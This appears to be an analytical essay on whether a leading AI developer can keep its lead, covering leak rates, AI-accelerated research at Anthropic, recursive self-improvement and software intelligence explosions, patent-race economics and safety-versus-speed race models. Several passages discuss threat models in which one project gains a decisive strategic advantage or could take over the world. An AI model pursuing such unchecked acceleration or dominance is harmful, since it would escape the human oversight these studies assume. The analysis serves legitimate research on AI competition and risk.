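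Ideas may also matter less in AI. If progress comes mainly from building larger systems with known techniques, as some researchers believe, a spy has no equivalent of the plutonium design to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that much of a good researcher's skill is a sense of which problems are worth trying, and that this sense is very hard to write down. A spy can therefore pass on the methods behind today's model but probably not the judgement needed to produce the next one. The Soviet Union couldn't easily solve this problem by bringing its spies home to work there, because it did not fully trust them, but an AI developer can lawfully hire a competitor's researchers.

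Motives would probably be different too. Most atomic spies acted out of political belief, and an AI researcher might pass on secrets out of nationalism or a conviction that science should be open. But private companies offer larger financial rewards, and the penalties for stealing from them are lower than for betraying military secrets.

In other ways, AI is easier to steal than the atomic bomb was. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after it obtained the bomb's design, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. AI developers also sell products that rivals can study, which the Manhattan Project did not.

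## Working out whether a lead grows, holds or shrinks

To stay ahead, a leader has to make new discoveries faster than its old ones spread. A small model can only illustrate how large a lead it can keep, because nobody has measured how fast discoveries leak.

### A simple model of the gap

Let *G* be the gap between the leader's methods and a single rival's, measured as the natural logarithm of how many times more efficient the leader's methods are. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so a leader whose methods improve threefold a year through its own discoveries adds 1.10 to its log efficiency each year, and a rival whose methods improve twofold through its own discoveries adds 0.69. The difference, 0.41, is *d*, the leader's advantage in rate of discovery.

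The *leak rate*, *L*, is the share of the gap that reaches the rival per year through hiring, reverse engineering, theft and every other channel. The rival's own discoveries count towards *d*, even when they repeat the leader's. The gap then changes at this rate:

dG/dt = d − L × G

The leader's faster research widens the gap, G, by a fixed amount, d, every year. Leaks close a fraction, L, of the gap each year, so they narrow it faster when it is large and the rival has more to copy. The gap stops changing when the two effects are equal, at G = d/L. Dividing that gap by 1.10, the leader's yearly progress, gives the lasting lead in years.

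| Leak rate *L* | Share of an existing gap that leaks close in a year | Lasting advantage in efficiency | Lasting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 1.2 times | 2 months |
| 1 | 63% | 1.5 times | 4 months |
| 0.25 | 22% | 5 times | 18 months |
| 0 | 0% | No limit | Grows by about 4 months a year |

A leak rate (*L*) of 1 means that a method takes a year on average to reach the rival. It does not close the whole gap in a year, because the rival copies less as the gap shrinks. DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared about 14 months after OpenAI discovered the method, which would put *L* a little below 1.

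These are months of progress in methods only. Effective compute is growing about fifteenfold a year, so a four-month lead in methods is a lead of just under two months overall.

A lead longer than d/L shrinks toward d/L. With a leak rate of 1, a 12-month lead falls to about seven months after one year and five and a half after two, and eventually approaches four.

Secrecy alone can't sustain a lead in this model. If the two developers make discoveries equally fast, *d* is zero and any lead shrinks towards zero unless nothing leaks. The lead halves every eight months at a leak rate of 1, and every two years and nine months at a rate of 0.25. If the rival is faster, it overtakes the leader even without leaks. For example, if the leader improves twofold a year and the rival threefold, a one-year lead would be gone in about 20 months.

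Strict security also appears to set the leader back more in this model than it did when the rival only copied. Suppose security slows the leader's research by 10%. The leader's annual gain falls from 1.10 to 0.99, but its advantage over the rival falls from 0.41 to 0.30, a loss of 27%. Security would have to cut the leak rate by at least 27% to preserve the lasting gap.

### When a lead speeds up the leader's research

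A developer that is ahead may also have better AI to do its research with. Let *k* be the strength of this feedback, so that a gap of *G* adds k × G to the leader's rate of discovery:

dG/dt = d + (k − L) × G

If *k* is 1, a leader whose methods were 2.7 times as efficient as its rival's (a gap of 1) would improve its methods about eightfold a year instead of threefold.

As long as the feedback strength *k* is smaller than the leak rate *L*, the lead still levels off, but at a higher level. With a leak rate of 1, the lasting lead rises from four months without feedback to nine months at *k* = 0.5 and 18 months at *k* = 0.75. If *k* exceeds *L*, the lead grows at an increasing rate, without limit. At *k* = 1.5, a four-month lead becomes 13 months after a year and 27 months after two, measured at the leader's original pace.

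Secrecy could therefore matter most when feedback is nearly as strong as leaks. Without feedback, cutting the leak rate from 1.25 to 1 lengthens the lasting lead by less than a month. With feedback (*k*) at 0.75, the same cut doubles the lead from nine months to 18, and cutting the leak rate below 0.75 would let the lead keep growing.

The feedback works only if the leader's researchers have better AI than the rival's researchers. A leader that sells its best model therefore weakens the feedback, even if it keeps its methods secret.

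The leader also faces harder discoveries than its rival, because it has already made the easier ones. If discoveries get harder faster than better AI can make up for it, *k* is negative and the lead shrinks faster than it would from leaks alone.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Most of the public evidence on this feedback comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

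The share of work AI does is not a measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May, but this too is a share of work, not a speed-up. The index behind the 26% may also be unreliable, since Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky.

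Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below a doubling and it considered it plausible that the speed had more than doubled.

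Brinsa learned this from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

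The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi adds that the acceleration is much easier to see when the data include models Anthropic has not released.

But the estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. The difference could mean that Anthropic is accelerating more than its competitors, but Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

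The index may exaggerate general improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the acceleration could increase as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about that.

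Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is different from the company's overall productivity. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing. It also warned that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

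We couldn't work out *k* from METR's estimate even if it were precise, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past. AI makes a lead grow only if the leader's AI helps it more than its rivals' AI helps them. OpenAI also uses its own models for research, and if it has sped up as much as Anthropic, Anthropic has gained nothing relative to OpenAI. Anthropic's best released model was level with OpenAI's on Epoch's index in early December, so there is no sign in released models that Anthropic is moving ahead.

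Anthropic seems to think it knows something that would help its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

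If he is right, ways of using AI in research are themselves valuable secret methods. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's rivals already know about these methods.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. Better AI has to improve research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of each new discovery. They estimate the strength of this loop by multiplying three quantities:

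- **The return to research.** Both the efficiency of methods and the effort that goes into research have roughly tripled each year, so a 1% rise in effort corresponds to about a 1% rise in efficiency.
- **The effect of better methods on AI.** A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points.
- **The effect of better AI on research.** Researchers know least about this one, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would need to be.

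Each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

The real figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. If that whole gain came from the 16 points of progress since early 2025, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the effect of each point to be growing. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

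Their threshold is for self-sustaining acceleration in progress as a whole, and a runaway lead requires more. In the gap model, such acceleration means only that *k* is above zero, because a more advanced developer then improves faster than one behind it. For the lead to run away, *k* must also exceed the leak rate. If methods improve threefold a year and 1% more research effort produces 1% more discoveries, the required gain per ECI point rises from 15% to about 19% at a leak rate of 0.25, 29% at 1 and 43% at 2.

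So a leader with good secrecy needs much weaker feedback for its lead to keep growing. But at 9% a point, *k* would be about −0.5, because the leader's next discoveries get harder faster than its AI gets better. With a leak rate of 1, the lasting lead would be three months instead of four. Combining the two models is rough. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming much more useful, so the current figure could be higher.

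Several bottlenecks could weaken the feedback even if it becomes strong. AI can propose experiments faster than a developer's compute can run them, and some better methods may help only in larger training runs. Progress may also depend on data that AI can't easily produce. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than with others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". For example, if the code that runs on a company's chips achieves half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double it. A leader might extend its lead for a year through such improvements, then slow down while its rivals made the same ones.

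They nonetheless warn that developers with only slightly different technical skill could end up with very different capabilities if progress started to accelerate by itself.

### If AI does all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines what would happen once AI could do all the work of improving AI software. It assumes the amount of computer hardware stays fixed. Better software then lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, and they improve the software further.

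They explain the possible outcomes with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two of these AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (two, then six, then 18), the doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first takes two months, the second takes one and a half, and later ones are shorter still. Progress then accelerates until it reaches a physical limit. Without a limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

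Forethought uses *r* for the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Epoch AI estimated *r* at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates in other areas ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for a type of logic problem, and a preliminary analysis suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

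Forethought guesses that full automation might shorten the doubling time for AI software from about six months to one or two. In the gap model, *k* is the annual logarithmic growth rate of software times (1 − 1/*r*). With *r* at 1.4, *k* is about 1.2 if software doubles every two months and 2.4 if it doubles every month. Either would exceed a leak rate of 1, so the lead would keep growing. With *r* at 0.8, *k* would be negative and the lead would shrink even with perfect secrecy.

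Whether a lead grows, holds or shrinks therefore depends on *r*, which researchers know only roughly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort grow equally fast, which corresponds to an *r* of 1, exactly on the borderline. The image-recognition estimate uses the number of researchers to represent all research effort. It also measures only the efficiency of training models, while Forethought's argument depends on the efficiency of running them as well.

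If *r* stayed above 1, progress and the feedback would both keep getting faster. The feedback would eventually exceed any fixed leak rate, even one high enough to stop the lead from growing at first. Secrecy would then affect how soon the lead began to grow, and whether that happened before a rival caught up.

The strongest objections are that a million AI researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments, and that training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress, but argues that better algorithms could speed up experiments and training. Economists have tried to estimate how well extra researchers can substitute for extra compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

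### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead without a sudden takeoff

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a project could get a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress were gradual and spread across many projects. He began from Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo claimed that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last three centuries. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to 30 years. He put the chance at 30% or more that some project would be able to take over the world this way.

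In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all published innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead. The usual objection is that no single project could produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, but Kokotajlo replied that a project wouldn't have to do that to lead.

Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year. The leader makes ten and keeps them secret, its nearest rival makes eight and also keeps them secret, and everyone else publishes the remaining 82. After three years, the leader can use 276 discoveries and the rival 270. The leader made a tenth of the discoveries but knows more than anyone else, and its lead grows by two discoveries a year. This example corresponds to a leak rate of zero in the gap model.

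The number of rivals matters more than this example suggests. If five rivals each make eight secret discoveries a year, only 50 a year are published. After three years, the leader can use 180 discoveries and each rival can use 174. But if the rivals made different discoveries and shared them with each other, each could use 270, far more than the leader.

Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to organise, because AI research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. He also thought a successful coalition would itself count as a project, so a single group would still be in front. His first point is weaker now because frontier research needs so much compute, and companies could pool compute without putting all their researchers in one building. The companies would still have to keep their discoveries from the leader, which gets harder with every company that joins.

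Hoarding also costs money. Kokotajlo noted that investors and parent companies often support unprofitable AI developers for years, and gave the example of DeepMind, which was losing roughly a billion dollars a year. Anthropic now spends nearly ten times that on compute every quarter, so a leader that sold nothing would need extraordinarily rich backers or a government to fund it.

The historical comparison also has problems. A country 30 years ahead in 1900 would have had better ships, guns and factories, whereas a company ahead in AI software might have none of these. Kokotajlo recalled, with some uncertainty, that England tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. He thought AI projects leak much less than whole economies. That is plausible for the secretive project he had in mind, but less so for a developer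 that sells its models to the public.

### Why the same lead is worth more when progress is faster

If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer that is six months ahead has methods about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If progress is twice as fast, the same six-month lead makes its methods three times as efficient as the rival's. At ten times the original speed, it makes them 243 times as efficient.

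Kokotajlo's argument relies on this effect. He imagined a leader that starts a year ahead and loses half its lead to spying, sales and leaks, but ends up in a stronger position because progress has accelerated in the meantime. He compared the remaining six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the 10- to 100-fold speed-up he started from, six months would equal only five to 50 years, so his conclusion requires a speed-up in the upper part of that range or above it.

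The lead also depends on whether leaks speed up as much as research does. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research at both the leader and its rival. If the leak rate stays at 1, the lasting lead is still about four months, but the leader's advantage in efficiency rises from 1.5 times to 2.25 times. If the leak rate doubles too, the advantage stays at 1.5 times and the lead shrinks to about two months.

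Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up only a little, because people and institutions would still be much the same, though he was not very confident about this. He is probably right about some channels. A spy still needs time to win a colleague's trust, and an engineer who changes jobs still has to give notice. But reverse-engineering a competitor's product is itself research, so AI that doubles the pace of research could double the pace of copying. Distillation is already fast, since a rival can start collecting a new model's answers within a day of its release.

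Faster research would therefore make the leader's products a more important source of leaks than its people. An occasional theft would matter less, because the stolen method might be obsolete by the time a spy delivered it, but a rival able to study each new model on the day of release would be a greater threat.

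## Judging whether rivals give up, stay in or overtake

In the gap model, the rival never stops doing research. A real rival has to decide whether to keep paying for research. If it gives up, the leader can stay ahead even if the leader's methods leak. Economists have studied this decision mostly through patent races, in which companies compete for one discovery and the first to make it takes most of the reward.

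### When a small lead makes a rival quit

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can drive a rival out. In its first model, two companies do research at the same fixed pace, and each one's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. The prize is big enough to make the research worthwhile for one company alone, but if two started with no experience and kept going until one won, both would expect to lose money.

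The follower quits immediately because it can foresee how the race would go. A company with enough experience can expect a profit even if its rival stays in, and the leader reaches that point first because it started earlier and works at the same pace. The follower would then have to drop out and lose what it had spent, so it does better not to start. Luck also affects who makes the discovery, but even a follower with almost as good a chance as the leader will quit unless it can hope to become the favourite.

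This result requires that the follower can never overtake the leader in experience. It doesn't require a fixed pace, because a leader that can watch its rival continuously can speed up whenever the rival does. It also requires a prize too small to support both companies, which is doubtful for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing models, and customers pay for models that are slightly worse than the best. If two companies can both expect a profit, neither has a reason to leave just because it is behind.

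In older models of patent races, past research has no effect on a company's current chance of success, so nobody can get ahead and everyone competes until somebody wins. AI is closer to this case when methods leak or go out of date within months, because the leader's earlier research then gives it little advantage.

### Jumps and hidden effort

*Leapfrogging* means overtaking the leader without first passing through its position. Fudenberg and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any way a follower can become the favourite, and describe two such ways.

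A follower can overtake the leader in a race with stages, where companies need a preliminary invention before they can work on the final product. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower might drop out at once, stay for a limited time or stay to the end. If it gets lucky, it can make the preliminary invention first, and the former leader may then quit. Reasoning models were an advance of this kind, though OpenAI's rivals copied the method within months of its announcement and none of the main ones had to quit.

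A follower can also catch up before the leader notices. In this version of the model, a company can take one step or pay more than twice as much to take two, and it sees its rival's choice only after making its own. A follower two or more steps behind quits, but one that is a single step behind may try to catch up by taking two steps at once.

Suppose the prize is $10 billion, one step costs $1 billion and two steps cost $3 billion. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the follower were certain to quit, the leader would save money by going slowly, but the follower could then sprint to a tie, which gives it an even chance of the prize. If the follower were certain to sprint, the leader would sprint too and win. So both have to be unpredictable. The leader goes slowly 60% of the time, and the follower quits 60% of the time. The follower therefore draws level in 24%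 of races and wins 12%, and its average winnings just cover its costs.

A shorter delay makes it harder for a follower to catch up unseen. When Fudenberg and colleagues halve the delay, the largest gap at which the follower still competes also halves. With no delay, a follower competes only if it is level with the leader.

In this model, the follower benefits from secrecy because the leader can't see the follower's current effort. A follower two steps behind quits only because it knows how far behind it is. If it thought it might be one step behind, it might sprint, so a leader that hides its position may keep rivals in the race that would otherwise have left. This inference goes a little beyond the model, in which both companies always know each other's past progress.

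### Rivals that do not know they are behind

*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) examines what happens when competitors can't see each other's progress. In its model, two competitors have to complete two stages, and neither is sure that the first is possible. News that one has completed the first stage encourages the other by showing that it is possible, but also discourages the other by showing that it is now less likely to win.

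If the news is public, the laggard stays in only if the final prize is at least

(c/μ) × (1 + (2μ + r)/λ)

Here *c* is the yearly cost of research, *r* is the interest rate, and λ and μ are the yearly rates at which a competitor completes the first and second stages. The first part, c/μ, is the smallest prize that would keep the leader working. Suppose the second stage takes a year on average and the interest rate is 10%. To keep the laggard in the contest, the prize must be about twice that minimum if the laggard needs six months on average to complete the first stage, and about five times if it needs two years.

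On this model, secret methods make a visible lead more discouraging because the laggard takes longer to reproduce the leader's work. A leader that wants its rivals to quit should therefore hide its methods but show rivals how far ahead it is. But a demonstration also proves that the method works, which helps any rival that stays in.

Rivals can eventually lose hope even when a leader hides its lead. Suppose two competitors both know that the first stage is possible and takes six months on average, and that the second takes a year on average. A competitor still working on the first stage after six months should think there is a 56% chance that the other has finished it. If it is still on that stage after a year, with no news and no winner, the chance is 77%. It might then quit even if its rival is also still on the first stage.

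Bimpikis and colleagues compared contests with the same expected spending on prizes and found that somebody was more likely to finish when progress was hidden, because competitors took longer to conclude that the project was impossible. When somebody did finish, it took longer than with full disclosure. The comparison doesn't measure how much a visible lead discourages rivals, because the final prize was large enough to keep the laggard competing after it learned it was behind. When the second stage was much slower than the first, the organiser did better still by staying silent for a fixed period and then revealing any progress.

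Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) found in *Contests for Experimentation* that disclosing success immediately is best if the winner takes the whole prize, though hiding it can help if the organiser also changes how it divides the prize. Their contest requires only one breakthrough, so nobody can be partway to winning. In both studies, the best policy is the one that is best for an organiser that wants the innovation to happen. A leading AI developer may want its competitors to fail, so the same policy could be its worst option.

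### Whether the leader keeps investing

A follower's chances also depend on how hard the leader works. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less to gain from an innovation than a newcomer, because the new product replaces sales the monopolist already has. This is called the *replacement effect*. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described an opposing effect, *pre-emption*, in which a monopolist may gain more than a newcomer because owning the innovation keeps the newcomer out.

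Suppose a leading developer earns $6 billion a year from its current model. A better model would raise this to $10 billion. If a rival developed the better model first, the rival would earn $5 billion a year and the leader's income would fall to $2 billion.

| Situation | Leader's yearly gain from getting the model | Rival's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| The other company could not develop it | $4 billion (10 − 6) | $5 billion |
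| The other company would otherwise get it | $8 billion (10 − 2) | $5 billion |

The leader has less reason to invest than a newcomer if no rival threatens it. If one does, the leader has more reason than the newcomer, because one seller earns $10 billion while two competing sellers earn only $7 billion between them. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) describes their thesis that even a monopolist that is inefficient at research has reason to outspend more efficient rivals.

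Gilbert and Newbery's argument is strongest if the company that spends most is sure to win. Reinganum (1984) replied in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* that when success is uncertain, the incumbent will patent the innovation "less often than not", so lasting monopoly is much less of a worry.

The example shows how uncertainty about when a discovery will come can give the rival more reason to hurry than the leader. Suppose the new model makes the old one worthless, so the winner earns $10 billion a year and the loser earns nothing. At an interest rate of 10%, winning is worth $100 billion. Each company working alone would take five years on average to succeed. Ignoring research costs, the leader's position before the discovery is worth $52 billion and the rival's is worth $40 billion. The leader's is worth more because it still earns income from its old model. Immediate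 success would therefore gain the leader $48 billion and the rival $60 billion.

But with the original figures, in which the leader keeps some of its sales after losing, the leader would gain $40 billion from immediate success and the rival only $30 billion. The replacement effect is therefore more likely to dominate when a new model makes older ones almost worthless.

The record of AI models doesn't clearly favour either side. Challengers released nine of the 17 models that took first place on Epoch AI's index between February 2024 and June 2026, so incumbents won slightly less than half the time, as Reinganum's argument would suggest. But incumbents usually faced several challengers, so eight wins out of 17 is more than an equal share. OpenAI was plainly willing to make its own best model obsolete.

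### Leads that pay for themselves

A leading AI developer can spend what it earns on staying ahead, whereas a patent race ends when somebody wins the prize. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) offers a way to tell a temporary head start from a self-reinforcing lead. It models two blocs of countries rather than companies, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

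Better AI is used more widely, which provides data and experience that improve the AI, and extra income that pays for more hardware. The follower tends to close each gap through imitation and investment. Sytsma calls a lead a *decisive economic advantage* when the feedback from wider use outweighs imitation and investment, so that the follower can't catch up by its own efforts. This does not mean that the leader can dominate anyone by force.

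If hardware is plentiful and quality does not feed on itself directly, the lead grows when

β × ρ > a × b

Here β is how strongly wider use improves quality, ρ is how strongly better quality increases use, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close without feedback. If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, because their product is only 0.01, but grows if both are 0.3, because their product is 0.09. In this model, whether a lead fades or becomes permanent doesn't depend on its initial size.

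AI methods may spread too fast for this loop to work easily. The history of reasoning models suggests a leak rate of about 1, whereas Sytsma lets the quality gap close at a rate of at most 0.3. If *a* is 1 and *b* is still 0.2, β and ρ would each have to be about 0.45 for the loop to work. But two blocs may exchange methods more slowly than two companies in San Francisco do.

Hardware can also limit how widely the leader uses its AI. Any lead then depends on how much of its extra income the leader invests in hardware. Sytsma considers investment from 0.3% to 10% of a bloc's output, where 10% is comparable to a wartime mobilisation. In the third quarter of 2025, cloud companies were spending about $410 billion a year on infrastructure, or roughly 0.4% of world output. If the gaps in quality and hardware both close at a rate of 0.2, β would have to be almost 10 for the lead to grow at that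 level of investment, and the highest value Sytsma considers is 1. Even with β at 1, investment would have to reach about 3% of output. So at 2025 levels of spending, reinvesting in hardware looks too weak to give one bloc a lasting lead by itself.

Individual AI companies invest far more heavily for their size. Anthropic now spends on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. OpenAI started with much more compute, but Anthropic's spending is growing faster, so Anthropic has been catching up in hardware. If OpenAI's early lead had let it invest more and so extend that lead, the gap should have widened.

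The loop may be stronger against poorer developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu. If Anthropic's spending quadruples in a year and theirs only doubles, a tenfold gap becomes a twentyfold one. But both sides can also raise money from investors, which weakens the link between a developer's revenue and its spending. A developer that is behind in sales can keep buying chips as long as some investors believe it will catch up.

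Sytsma also ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The lead faded in only about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These figures are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges from which the assumptions were drawn. For example, the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself could fall anywhere between closing at 0.3 and growing at 0.5, with every value equally likely. So, by assumption, better AI directly speeds up further improvement in about five-eighths of the simulations. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Investment in hardware produced 80 of the other 82, and the loop between use and quality produced two.

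A longer head start made the gap more extreme but hardly changed how often the lead grew. Whether self-improving AI was driving the growth mattered more once the follower tried to stop the lead from growing. Sytsma tested a package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. A medium-strength package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of those with it.

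### Who has left the frontier, and who has joined or returned

A visible lead is not enough to make rivals quit. GPT-4 held first place for a year, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind both went on to take first place from OpenAI. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, and within about two years xAI's Grok 4 was half a point from the top. DeepSeek and Moonshot also moved close to the frontier during these years.

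Developers that fell behind have often come back. Anthropic's public models went from about five months behind OpenAI's in April 2026 to narrowly ahead by September. Google was more than four months behind in September but topped a different index in October. Meta rebuilt its models after Llama 4 and kept competing, although it was still more than six months behind in September.

Some of these recoveries were smaller than the public scores suggest. Anthropic already had Claude Mythos when it looked five months behind, so it knew its real position was better. Rivals therefore have reason not to quit over a poor public ranking, and a leader shouldn't count on them quitting.

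The leak about Mythos was a small test of whether such news deters rivals. OpenAI did not give up, and by the end of April it had released GPT-5.5, which seemed almost as good at cyberattacks. OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before the leak, so the episode shows only that the news did not stop a rival that was already close.

Inflection AI, an American start-up, left the frontier in March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. Less than two weeks earlier, Inflection had claimed that its newest model was close to GPT-4. It dropped out despite the small gap it claimed, as Fudenberg and colleagues' first model would predict. But Inflection also had far less money than Google or Meta, and a shortage of customers or capital could have ended its attempt even if nobody had been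 ahead.

A developer can also give up the race without leaving the market. If Epoch AI is right that some Chinese developers aim for cheap, adequate models, they may have decided that they can't match American spending. That would be a kind of deterrence, though caused by the leader's compute rather than its secret methods. They could easily reverse that decision if they got more chips.

The developers that stayed are much easier to count than the companies that never entered. Some investors may have put their money elsewhere because of OpenAI's lead, and no ranking of models would show it. The record is therefore better evidence that a lead of a few months doesn't drive out established, well-funded rivals than that it deters no one from entering.

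These rivals also had good reasons to stay. They could sell models that were not the best, copy new methods within months and hope to find the next breakthrough themselves. A leader whose own AI greatly sped up its research could move ahead too fast for rivals to catch up by copying its methods or finding the next breakthrough. If its products also became so much better that nobody would pay for the second-best model, even a well-funded rival might do better to quit.

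## Predicting whether a more secure leader takes more care

A leader that expects to stay ahead can spend time on testing and safeguards that it might skip with a rival close behind. This is the usual reason for expecting a secure leader to take more care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turned the argument into a small mathematical model. In that model, a wider lead results in more care, but later models describe situations in which a wider lead makes a disaster more likely.

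### Capability, safety and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

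Suppose first that everyone's capability is public. Let Δ be the leader's margin in capability over the second team, and *s* the leader's safety. The second team can win only by choosing a safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It does better to let the leader win as long as *s* × *e* is no more than Δ. The safest the leader can be without being overtaken is therefore

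s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the margin or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%. All teams have the same enmity in this model, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The precautions a leader can take without risking its lead therefore depend on how badly its rivals want to stop it from winning, not on how friendly it feels towards them.

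One unit of capability equals the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. To convert this to months, suppose full precautions would take half a year. In the gap model, leak rates of 2, 1 and 0.25 gave lasting leads of two, four and 18 months. At an enmity of 1, a leader with those leads would choose a safety of about 0.33, 0.67 and 1, respectively. Secret methods therefore make the leader more careful here, but only because they widen its margin. Extra compute that widened the margin by the same amount would have the same effect.

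Secrecy might also increase enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or merging projects, and acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust. If secret methods raised the leader's margin from 0.3 to 0.4 but its rival's enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

### Hiding how far ahead the leader is

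Secrecy of position has a different effect. It leaves the margin unchanged, but the teams no longer know the margin when they choose their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ and there are *n* teams:

- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Every team chooses a safety of µ/(en), up to 1.
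- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, *c*, and chooses a safety of c/(en − e + 1), up to 1.
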